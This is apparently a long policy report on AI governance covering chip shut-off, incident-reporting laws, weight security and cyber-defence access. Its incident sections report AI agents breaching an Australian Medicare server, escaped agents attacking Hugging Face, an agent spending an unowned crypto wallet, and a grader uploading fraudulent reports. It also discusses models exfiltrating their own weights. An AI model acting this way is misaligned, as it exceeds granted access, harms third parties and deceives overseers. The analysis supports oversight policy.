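Adding remote shut-off would change chip tracking more than any other addition. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) objects that even the Chip Security Act's tracking would give hackers a new way in. Hackers who break into a system that only reports locations learn where the chips are, but if the system can also switch chips off, they may be able to stop the hospitals and banks that depend on them.

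Buterin strongly distrusts central control but has sketched a shut-off he could accept. Industrial AI chips would run only if they received fresh signatures every week from three international bodies. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could stop one country's machines, or a political opponent's, while keeping others running. Plan A makes shut-off mutual in a cruder way, by letting each side disable the other's new computers, which the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

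A shut-off that the United States alone controlled would have no such protection, and foreign buyers may suspect that any American tracking system contains one. A manufacturer can promise that its chips only report their location, but a data centre in Kuala Lumpur cannot easily confirm this. Martin reports for the trade outlet CRN that Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence as an open-source project. Customers can therefore inspect the software, but they would still have to trust the chip it runs on.

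## Incident reporting and disclosure from inside AI companies

Chip counts show how much computing power a company has, and outside testers see a model for a few weeks. Only the company's own staff see most of what goes wrong during the rest of the year. Incident reporting rules should pass some of that knowledge to governments. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that, for now, companies mostly decide how, when and what to report.

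### What three sets of rules require

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and a person is hurt or killed as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.
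- The developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The amended text of New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers more. Signing the code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. But the duty it spells out comes from the EU's AI Act, which binds every developer of the most capable models on the European market.

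| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| What counts | The four kinds above | The same four | Serious harm to people, rights, property or infrastructure; serious cyber breaches, including theft of weights |
| Who must be told | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
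| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| If lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate rule |
| What is published | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Yearly anonymised summary from 2028 | No routine publication |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

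California does not require AI companies to report the theft of model weights, even those of the world's best model, unless someone is hurt. It can fine a company with $50 billion in annual revenue at most $1 million for hiding an incident, while the EU can fine the same company up to $1.5 billion.

In the American reports, a developer must give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), the lawyers Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may need an investigation to establish whether a model was deceptive or has increased catastrophic risk. Regulators want reports to help them find such things out, but the law requires a report only once they have been established. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of anything unexpected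 that reveals advanced abilities in dangerous fields or a security failure, and would let an agency adjust what must be reported.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an internal system without the safeguards usual in public models, was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from nearly 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, and it retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal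 information or credentials.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had recorded it | 19 June to 12 August, at the latest | 54 |
| Until OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Until the prime minister's office heard | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

The breach almost certainly fell outside SB 53, which would otherwise have given OpenAI until 27 August to tell California, counting 15 days from 12 August. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and no one has reported that the agent deceived OpenAI in getting past an Australian server's defences. California's officials had already excluded a more dramatic case, the July attack on Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI agents. An official of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that this attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco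 news site Mission Local.

New York required no report because the RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. If the act had been in force, its 72-hour reporting deadline would have fallen on 15 August, but the shared definition would have excluded the breach in New York too.

The European code comes closest to covering the case. It gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so a report would have been due by 17 August. OpenAI could have argued that the intrusion wasn't serious, or that the AI Act didn't apply because it governs models on the European market and this agent was running inside the company.

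None of the three would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. SB 53 allows California to pass reports to state and federal bodies but doesn't mention foreign governments. The AI Act lets the European Commission share confidential information with countries that have signed an agreement to protect it, but that is a slow way to warn a government about a vulnerability in its own server. A better rule would require the developer to notify the victim directly and immediately whenever its model enters a system without permission.

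An immediate report on 12 August would have cut only 29 days from the 92-day delay, because most of it came before OpenAI knew about the breach. OpenAI found the breach only by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". All three deadlines start when the company learns of an incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly has less to report. A reporting law therefore also needs to require a minimum standard of monitoring.

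The Australian government also lost time. OpenAI emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily sweep. Confirming the flaw took until 15 September. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a United Nations speech and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. A staffed contact point for AI incidents would have cost Australia very little.

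### Models that only the company uses

The agents in the Medicare and Hugging Face cases included models that the public couldn't use. Arnold and Llerena expect this to be common, since developers are the first and heaviest users of their own models and often run them with fewer safeguards.

SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. New York has the same rule, except that its office must approve any other schedule. If a company's assessment is shallow, the state learns little from the summary. Requiring every assessment to answer a set list of questions would remove the incentive to avoid those questions.

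Internal use can reveal problems that a company's tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed in new ways once staff began using it. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. Other developers building similar models could use this account, but SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to publish it.

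It is also uncertain how well companies follow existing rules. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A month later the Midas Project, a watchdog, said that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one for loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that this might break the law, since SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks.

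### Whistleblowers

An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a required report was never filed. SB 53 bars developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who warns the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell directors about the disclosures each quarter. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

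SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrow because it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces the limits to late amendments. Suppose a database engineer who isn't covered notices in the logs that an AI agent has been probing foreign government websites. California's general whistleblower law still protects the engineer for reporting a breach of the law, but neither statute clearly protects the engineer for reporting a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 also doesn't protect covered employees who go to a journalist.

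New York dropped whistleblower protection from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect contractors as well as employees, cover reports of serious dangers to public safety or national security even when no law forbids them, and stop companies from using contracts to waive these rights. The bill went to a Senate committee, and there is no sign that Congress has passed it. The bill would close most of the gap that leaves the database engineer unprotected. It protects disclosures to officials and managers, who can keep them confidential, but not to the public, which may reassure people who want one lab to lead and worry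 about leaks.

### What OpenAI's nineteen cases revealed

OpenAI began publishing cases systematically after outsiders exposed one. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI admitted the next day that it hadn't disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports.

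By 16 October, 19 incidents had come to light. The earliest was from January and the latest from 6 October, but most happened in May or June and were disclosed months later. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes the newest ones. One agent bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet that wasn't its own and used it to pay for something after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

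Outsiders could learn a good deal from these accounts. Both agents questioned in their written reasoning whether they were acting ethically or had permission, then carried on. A monitor that read this reasoning could have flagged these doubts. In the hospital case, an automated grader, a second model that scored the first one's work, didn't consistently mark the behaviour as a problem. This fits, but doesn't prove, an explanation the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had suggested, that earlier training rewarded successful cheating whenever the scoring program failed to notice it. In the October case, a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports on an evaluation. Any developer that uses models to grade models now has a reason to check its graders.

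The cases don't show how common such behaviour is, because the nineteen incidents might come from a million runs or many billions, and OpenAI chose which ones to publish. OpenAI had also warned more than 100 organisations about misaligned agent activity by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The two numbers are compatible, since one case can affect many organisations, but readers can't match the warnings to the cases. The report also doesn't name the government website in the hospital case. A company that lists more cases may have searched harder than its competitors, so the number of cases is a poor way to rank developers.

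METR and Redwood Research, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, worked under even tighter limits. They established that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI let them review only 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Regulators with investigative powers could have asked about both.

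### How each vision could use the reports

People who want a pause hope that incidents will persuade governments where arguments have failed. Events in the summer of 2026 partly support that hope. On 3 September State Senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, joined other lawmakers in calling for slower development at frontier companies. He did not call for a pause, because he thinks the open models already in circulation make one unachievable. Making a halt depend on an incident is also risky, because the warning comes late, especially if detection takes 54 days, and a capable system that hides its misalignment might cause no visible incident until it can do great harm. Supporters of a pause need incident reports as evidence, but would be unwise to agree that governments should wait for an incident before acting.

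The benefit for defenders is more immediate. While OpenAI kept its account of the Medicare flaw in its files, anyone else could have found the same flaw. A report that names the flaw lets the owner fix it, and a bulletin lets every agency with similar software do the same. Buterin's followers have reason to favour warning many victims directly over keeping a confidential file in one government office, which strengthens central power and does not fix the flaw by itself.

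An AI company that intends to use its lead over competitors to improve safety needs to know whether it is doing so. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, said that OpenAI seemed to have "continued business as usual" despite red flags before the Hugging Face attack. If he is right, automatic reports to the board, and to any government backing the company, would have shown them that the company was using its lead to move faster.

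Incident reports could prevent a war between rival powers. Australia is an American ally and took the intrusion as an accident by a careless company. If the agent had broken into a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have seen an attack from American computers, and after 83 days without an explanation they might have retaliated. IAPS has proposed a dialogue between the United States and China on AI incidents. American and Soviet naval officers held similar talks under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, meeting every year to review collisions and near misses.

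An AI version would also need a faster channel, so that one government could tell the other within days that a runaway agent had caused an incident and send logs to support the claim. The logs are essential, because without them a state could pass off deliberate espionage as an accident. Sharing them would expose some weaknesses in the sender's security, so the two governments would probably begin with incidents that had crossed a border, where the victim already holds half of the evidence. Neither side would have to agree to a pause or give up its lead, and supporters of all four visions could accept the arrangement.

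### Blame, secrets and public scares

Fear of punishment does discourage candour. As OpenAI disclosed more, California's attorney general subpoenaed it, and reports suggested that the Federal Trade Commission would escalate its own inquiry, according to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The investigations were reasonable, but another company watching them might decide to publish less. This is mainly a weakness of voluntary disclosure, under which the most open company attracts the most scrutiny. When reporting is mandatory, companies also take a risk by staying silent. OpenAI came round to this view, at least publicly, after opposing SB 53, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

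The American laws exempt reports from public records requests to avoid revealing capabilities to rivals. The laws arguably go too far. Some state laws also restrict what officials may do with the summaries on internal use, and Arnold and Llerena point out that information relevant to national security is of little use to a state agency that can't act on it.

The third worry is that a scare will produce a bad law. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that alarm over the incidents led Governor Newsom to order new safety rules in September, reviving parts of the vetoed SB 1047. Whether that was panic or a correction depends on one's view of the original bill. Congressman Ro Khanna's call for an institute to regulate reinforcement learning, the training method he blames for the Hugging Face attack, is a clearer example of the risk. A law aimed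 at the presumed cause of one accident may not prevent the next. Routine reporting makes such laws less likely, because legislators who have read about many small failures are less apt to base a law on a single large one.

### Confidential or public

Aviation uses both kinds of reporting. In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when to descend. United had warned its own pilots, but no system carried the warning to TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting confidential reports. Pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which could not punish them, took over collecting the reports.

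NASA removes names and other identifying details from aviation safety reports and publishes the lessons. It has received more than two million reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes its findings.

SB 53 adopts the confidentiality of aviation reporting but not its other protections. Developers report confidentially through a portal hosted by Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center, and the public can file reports there too. But Cal OES may pass a report to other officials, and the company gets no protection if the report shows that it broke its own safety framework. Anonymity is also harder to preserve with a handful of frontier developers than with thousands of pilots, so if a yearly summary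 mentions agents escaping a cybersecurity test, readers will know whose agents they were.

Under a system closer to aviation's, engineers and companies could report near misses to a body that can't fine them, and in return would receive immunity from penalties under the reporting law. The immunity shouldn't cover lawsuits by victims, because a company, unlike a tired pilot, can plan its conduct around legal protection. Once a model has harmed or entered someone else's system, an independent investigator would take over and publish the findings.

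There is a case for publishing far more than that. Arnold and Llerena observe that much of the best analysis of the Hugging Face attack came from people outside government, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, working from a few public facts. They wanted to know how secure the test environment was, what the agents had been rewarded for, how long the attack took to detect, and whether similar incidents had happened before. Answers would help every developer and let outsiders judge whether a frightening incident came from a dangerous model or a badly built test.

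AI companies could publish much of what they learn about failures without helping anyone train a stronger model. A company can explain that its grader rewarded cheating, and how it fixed the grader, without revealing its training methods. Details of how an agent evaded a monitor are riskier to publish, because attackers can read them and future models may train on them. Security researchers commonly wait about 90 days before publishing a software vulnerability so that the owner can fix it, and the same delay would suit most AI incidents. Supporters of a pause in AI development would also like companies to publish how fast their unreleased models are improving, but those who want to keep a lead will not agree to that.

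## Protecting model weights from theft

AI companies can be open about their failures and still have good reason to keep a model's weights secret. A developer can repair a faulty monitoring system or withdraw a model from sale, but it can't recall a stolen copy. The thief can strip out the safeguards, run the model where the developer can't see it, and pass it on.

Delaney and colleagues found that nearly every vision favours better security at AI developers. This is easy to accept when the thieves are criminals. When they are rival states, supporters of different visions have different interests, and the strongest protection has drawbacks that the general finding leaves out.

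### What a thief needs

A thief has to reach the weights, copy them and get the copy out. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, lists 38 methods that could help a thief do this, from cracking passwords and bribing staff to an armed break-in. Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another, so a heavily guarded data centre is little use if there is a second copy of the weights on an ordinary server.

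To run the model, the thief then needs computers and a description of its basic structure, which an expert might infer from the weights. Running a model is far cheaper than training one. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and less than half a cent for generating 1,000 tokens. At that price, $5,000 would buy about 750 million words.

The size of the weights helps defenders, since frontier models already took up terabytes in 2024. Suppose a company with a two-terabyte model limits outgoing traffic to the 40 megabytes a second that its customers need. Copying the model would take a thief 14 hours using the whole connection, which customers would notice, or 58 days using only 1% of it to stay hidden. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly free, while others expected them to fail and to obstruct legitimate work.

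### RAND's five levels

RAND defined five security levels by the strongest attackers a system could probably defeat.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of defence | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None specified | Standard products and basic training |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | None specified | Good practice everywhere, without gaps |
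| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | 2 | Few people with access, working through restricted software |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 4 | Specialised hardware, intensive vetting, less convenient work |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 | Isolated storage, and security ahead of keeping the service running |

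The extra layers matter because RAND assumed that a leading state would have tools years ahead of public knowledge. If an attacker had a 50% chance of getting through each layer, and the layers were independent, two layers would let through 25% of attempts, four about 6% and eight about 0.4%. Real layers are seldom fully independent, since one well-placed employee may be able to get past several.

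RAND did not estimate the cost of each level, but it expected cost and effort to rise steeply from one level to the next. At SL4, companies lose noticeable productivity. At SL5, engineers might be unable to fix a serious fault in a live service because nobody is allowed to connect a diagnostic device to the isolated network. Companies would also have to rethink how they build data centres, which could take years. In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was not yet possible and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

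The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The higher levels are therefore informed guesses about what would work. Engineers have since begun to fill in the details. A first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) appeared in May, and multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes an SL5 Task Force that is building prototypes.

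### Where the companies stand in 2026

Anthropic calls its current safeguards ASL-3, a level on its own scale, not RAND's. They aim to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. As ai.rud.is points out in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), they don't cover sophisticated insiders, or states that use chains of undiscovered software flaws. Anthropic acknowledges this and adds that no other frontier developer meets that standard either.

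Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends roughly SL4 for any developer whose models dramatically speed up AI research, for example by doubling the rate of progress. METR estimates that Anthropic has already reached about that point. Anthropic promises ambitious security research, but it won't commit to following the recommendation alone because it fears that less careful rivals would then set the pace of AI development. It has also delayed training its next model until January, partly to protect weights better, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026).

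Outsiders have been cautious in judging developers' security. In *Security*, an undated talk at an event held by the research group FAR.AI, a speaker guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or reaching SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave an earlier version of Anthropic's policy 10% for setting a measurable security target at each level of risk. Anthropic's August report lists ten controls on its weights, but the company redacted caveats on six of them without saying which. The redactions may keep useful hints from thieves, but they also make it nearly impossible for outsiders to judge the controls. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the trust overseeing the company could have requested an external review of the report and didn't.

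Nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. RAND counted at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024. The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the public had never heard about the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of.

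An incident in April 2026 illustrates why stolen weights would be much worse than stolen access. Contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to several Anthropic models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, which it could do because they were using the model on Anthropic's computers. If they had taken the weights, they could have run the model elsewhere, and Anthropic could not have cut them off.

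A misaligned model could also steal its own weights by copying them to outside computers, thereby escaping its developer's control. Safeguards designed to stop human thieves may not be enough to prevent this, and Mowshowitz is unconvinced that Anthropic can reliably stop future models from doing it.

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can acquire some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by training a weaker model on its outputs. This technique, called distillation, is often legitimate, as when developers make cheaper versions of their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges.

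That September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) also accused the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, in a joint advisory on distillation. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Later that month, OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

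It is hard to tell how much the copying matters. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of what DeepSeek used to train R1's base model. A small set of well-chosen examples can still teach a model a good deal late in its training. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of the disclosures measures how much Chinese AI depends on the practice. The accusations also come from the Chinese companies' competitors and a rival government.

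Guarding the weights does not stop distillation, so companies also have to watch their customers. Anthropic now shortens the reasoning its most capable public model displays, which makes the text less useful for training, but admits that this defence is "not yet highly robust". It counts an attack as successful if the copier obtains at least roughly 10,000 transcripts that clearly improve its model in a dangerous field. Blocking 99% of a campaign of 16 million exchanges would still leave 160,000, though one transcript may contain several exchanges. Anthropic expects theft to become more tempting as it closes off easier ways of getting at its models.

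### Who gains from strong protection

Supporters of a lead seem to have the simplest case for protecting weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a successful theft could erase years of technological advantage and make the race worse. But security measures that slow research also reduce the lead. If a company is six months ahead and its precautions slow its research by 10% while its rivals carry on as before, it loses about 1.2 months of its lead over a year. A theft would eliminate all six months, so by this measure the precautions are worthwhile only if they reduce the yearly chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points. If they slow research by 2%, the threshold is four points.

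This calculation covers only the company's own position and leaves out the harm a thief might do to everyone else, so companies left to themselves will tend to spend too little on security. multipliercg reports that their security teams try to avoid slowing development. A legal standard for all American developers would remove the competitive disadvantage among them, but not against foreign competitors.

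If AI development paused, model weights would need protecting for longer. A stolen model soon goes out of date while AI keeps advancing, but if training stops, today's best closed model might remain the best for years, and a country that stole it could continue developing it in secret. Inspectors would also want to know how each side was using its existing models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests confining the weights to a few data centres so that inspectors don't have to find and monitor every copy. Each side would have to convince the other that its weights were secure even against its own staff. Security that strong could take many years to build, so supporters of a pause have reason to want work on it to start now, before any treaty.

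People who put defence first don't want a dangerous model to become available before hospitals and power companies have prepared for it. Many of them approve of deliberately releasing some weights. A developer can announce such a release in advance, but a theft may give defenders no notice.

If the goal is coexistence between rival powers, the value of protecting model weights depends on who might steal them. Rival powers both want to keep advanced models away from terrorists and criminals, but they may feel differently about protection from each other. A state that can steal its competitor's best model has less to fear from falling behind, although it still needs enough chips to run the copy. If theft becomes impossible, that state may turn to sabotage.

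Protecting weights well also makes the milder kinds of sabotage harder. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic groups theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models as things to prevent, and isolating a computer from outside networks helps against all three. RAND's levels deal with theft and don't make a power station or a cooling plant harder to bomb. Under MAIM, if a state reached SL5, its rival might therefore have only the last resort left, a strike on that state's data centres.

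That is no reason for rivals to leave their models unguarded, since a leader who expects theft may rush to use an advantage before losing it. Rivals would need other reassurance, such as data centres each side can observe or tests both accept. Anthropic's policy takes a useful approach by calibrating protection to the strongest attackers outside any credible safety regime, so developers inside such a regime needn't treat one another as threats to their weights.

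The finding by Delaney and colleagues therefore holds most reliably up to about SL3, where the attackers are people no government wants to have a frontier model. Above that level, supporters of a lead and supporters of a pause still have strong reasons to keep raising security, but supporters of coexistence should consider what the rival will do next.

### What secrecy does to scrutiny and power

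Tight security can shut out the people who check a company's work. Some of RAND's experts insisted that at most a few dozen people should have authorised access to a model's weights. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants outside evaluators to have the same kind of access as employees. A company can do both if evaluators work through restricted software that lets them run experiments but not copy the model. Engineers have to design that software with researchers who study the model's internal workings in mind, because those researchers need more than a chat window. If outside access is only added later, a security team will have good grounds to refuse it.

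Monitoring can also weaken whistleblowing. Anthropic plans what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical development work and uses AI to look for security threats and worrying conduct by insiders. A system that detects a thief collecting files will probably also detect an engineer collecting evidence of a concealed accident. Companies could exclude their reporting channels from this monitoring and give staff a route to an official cleared to see the evidence, but these commitments would need the backing of whistleblower law.

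The same controls can restrain a developer's own executives. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers should be able to stop even their chief executives from bypassing the rules on internal use. People who fear concentrated power should welcome that, since they may worry more about a handful of executives with unrestricted access to the best model than about theft by outsiders. This depends on someone other than the chief executive controlling the monitoring.

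At the higher security levels, companies also work more closely with the state. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that they will need advice and support from intelligence and security agencies. RAND's SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence, and SL4 already includes vetting investors. An agency that helps guard a model learns where the weights are and how to reach them. RAND warned that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. A government could reduce this danger by having its agencies advise and test without standing access to the weights, and by making them report to legislators. Foreign governments might still see a commercial laboratory under intelligence protection as a military project.

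Expensive security also favours big companies. If SL4 cost $200 million a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would take 0.4% of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion and 40% of that of a company earning $500 million. A rule that applied to every developer could leave only a few very large companies in the market. Legislators can avoid most of this problem by tying the required security level to what a model can do, so that a small firm with a harmless model needs only ordinary precautions. Small firms with dangerous models would still have to pay for stronger security or rent space in a secure facility that several companies share.

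### Guarding weights without hiding research

Besides weights, AI companies hold secret techniques that make training cheaper or models more capable. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, adapted RAND's scheme to these techniques and found them harder to protect. A technique can be conveyed in a few lines of code or a short conversation, whereas terabytes of weights may take hours or weeks to smuggle out. The main defence is to limit how much each person knows. Against the most capable states, a company might need isolated buildings and restrictions on its researchers' travel, remote work and communication.

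Limits on what researchers can discuss are a serious drawback in a field that advances through conversation. A researcher who can't discuss a problem with another team may spend months repeating its mistakes, and fewer people can notice when a result is wrong or dangerous.

Someone can want the strictest protection for weights and still oppose keeping research methods secret. Supporters of a lead have the most to gain from secrecy, because a rival that learns the leader's methods needs less hardware to catch up. Publication suits defensive acceleration better, since it spreads knowledge beyond a few companies without giving everyone a finished model. It also suits coexistence, because a rival that can keep up by reading published research has less reason to steal or sabotage. Among supporters of a pause, MIRI would restrict the research itself, while Kokotajlo would rather have companies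 share it.

Safety research is a partial exception to the case for secrecy, even for those who want a lead. Amodei's plan for a "Race to the Top" relies on companies adopting safety techniques that others publish. But many results improve both safety and commercial value. For example, a better way of supervising an agent through a week-long task makes the agent safer and also more valuable as a product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organisation to decide which insights to protect, and a company deciding alone will be tempted to hide whatever is profitable or embarrassing. An outside reviewer who can read the unpublished work could at least challenge that choice.

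## Strengthening defences against AI-enabled attacks

Protecting a model's weights only delays attackers from getting an equally capable model. They may steal a copy, distil the model, or wait for open-weight models to catch up, which takes four to seven months on the British estimate. How much damage they can then do depends on what defenders have fixed in the meantime.

Two efforts from 2026 are far enough along to judge. One gives defenders early access to AI models that find software flaws. The other screens synthetic DNA orders so that nobody can simply buy the material needed to make a dangerous pathogen.

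### Who gets Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing working attacks on them. Instead of releasing it generally, the company gave access to about 50 organisations whose software many others rely on, including Amazon Web Services, Apple and Cisco. Anthropic added roughly 150 more organisations to this programme, Project Glasswing, in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

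Other defenders can apply to use Mythos and other strong models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, which have been in place since October.

| Tier | Who can apply | Permitted work | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | None by default | 2 days |
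| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised mock attacks, building attack tools | 75 | 2 weeks |
| Specialized | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

An individual applying to the lowest tier shows a photo ID. A company applying to the second tier needs evidence such as security certificates or a recent test report. The US government helps Anthropic review every application to the third tier. Anthropic normally keeps records of what approved users do to look for misuse.

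Anthropic tested the tiers with Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks from a cyber benchmark. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), the safeguards stopped an unapproved user on every task and a Defense user on 46. They never stopped a Red Team user, for whom the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as without safeguards. From the second tier up, safety therefore rests largely on vetting users and monitoring what they do. This can fail, as it did when contractors got hold of a Mythos key in April.

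### From finding a flaw to fixing it

Much of the world's software depends on open-source code maintained by small groups of people, often volunteers. When Claude finds a possible flaw in such code, one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it. If the flaw is real, the firm writes a private report for the maintainer. Details normally become public after the customary 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if the maintainer finishes one sooner. Maintainers can also get unreviewed reports on request.

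The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) keeps for this open-source work gave the following totals on 2 November.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, reviewed or not | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

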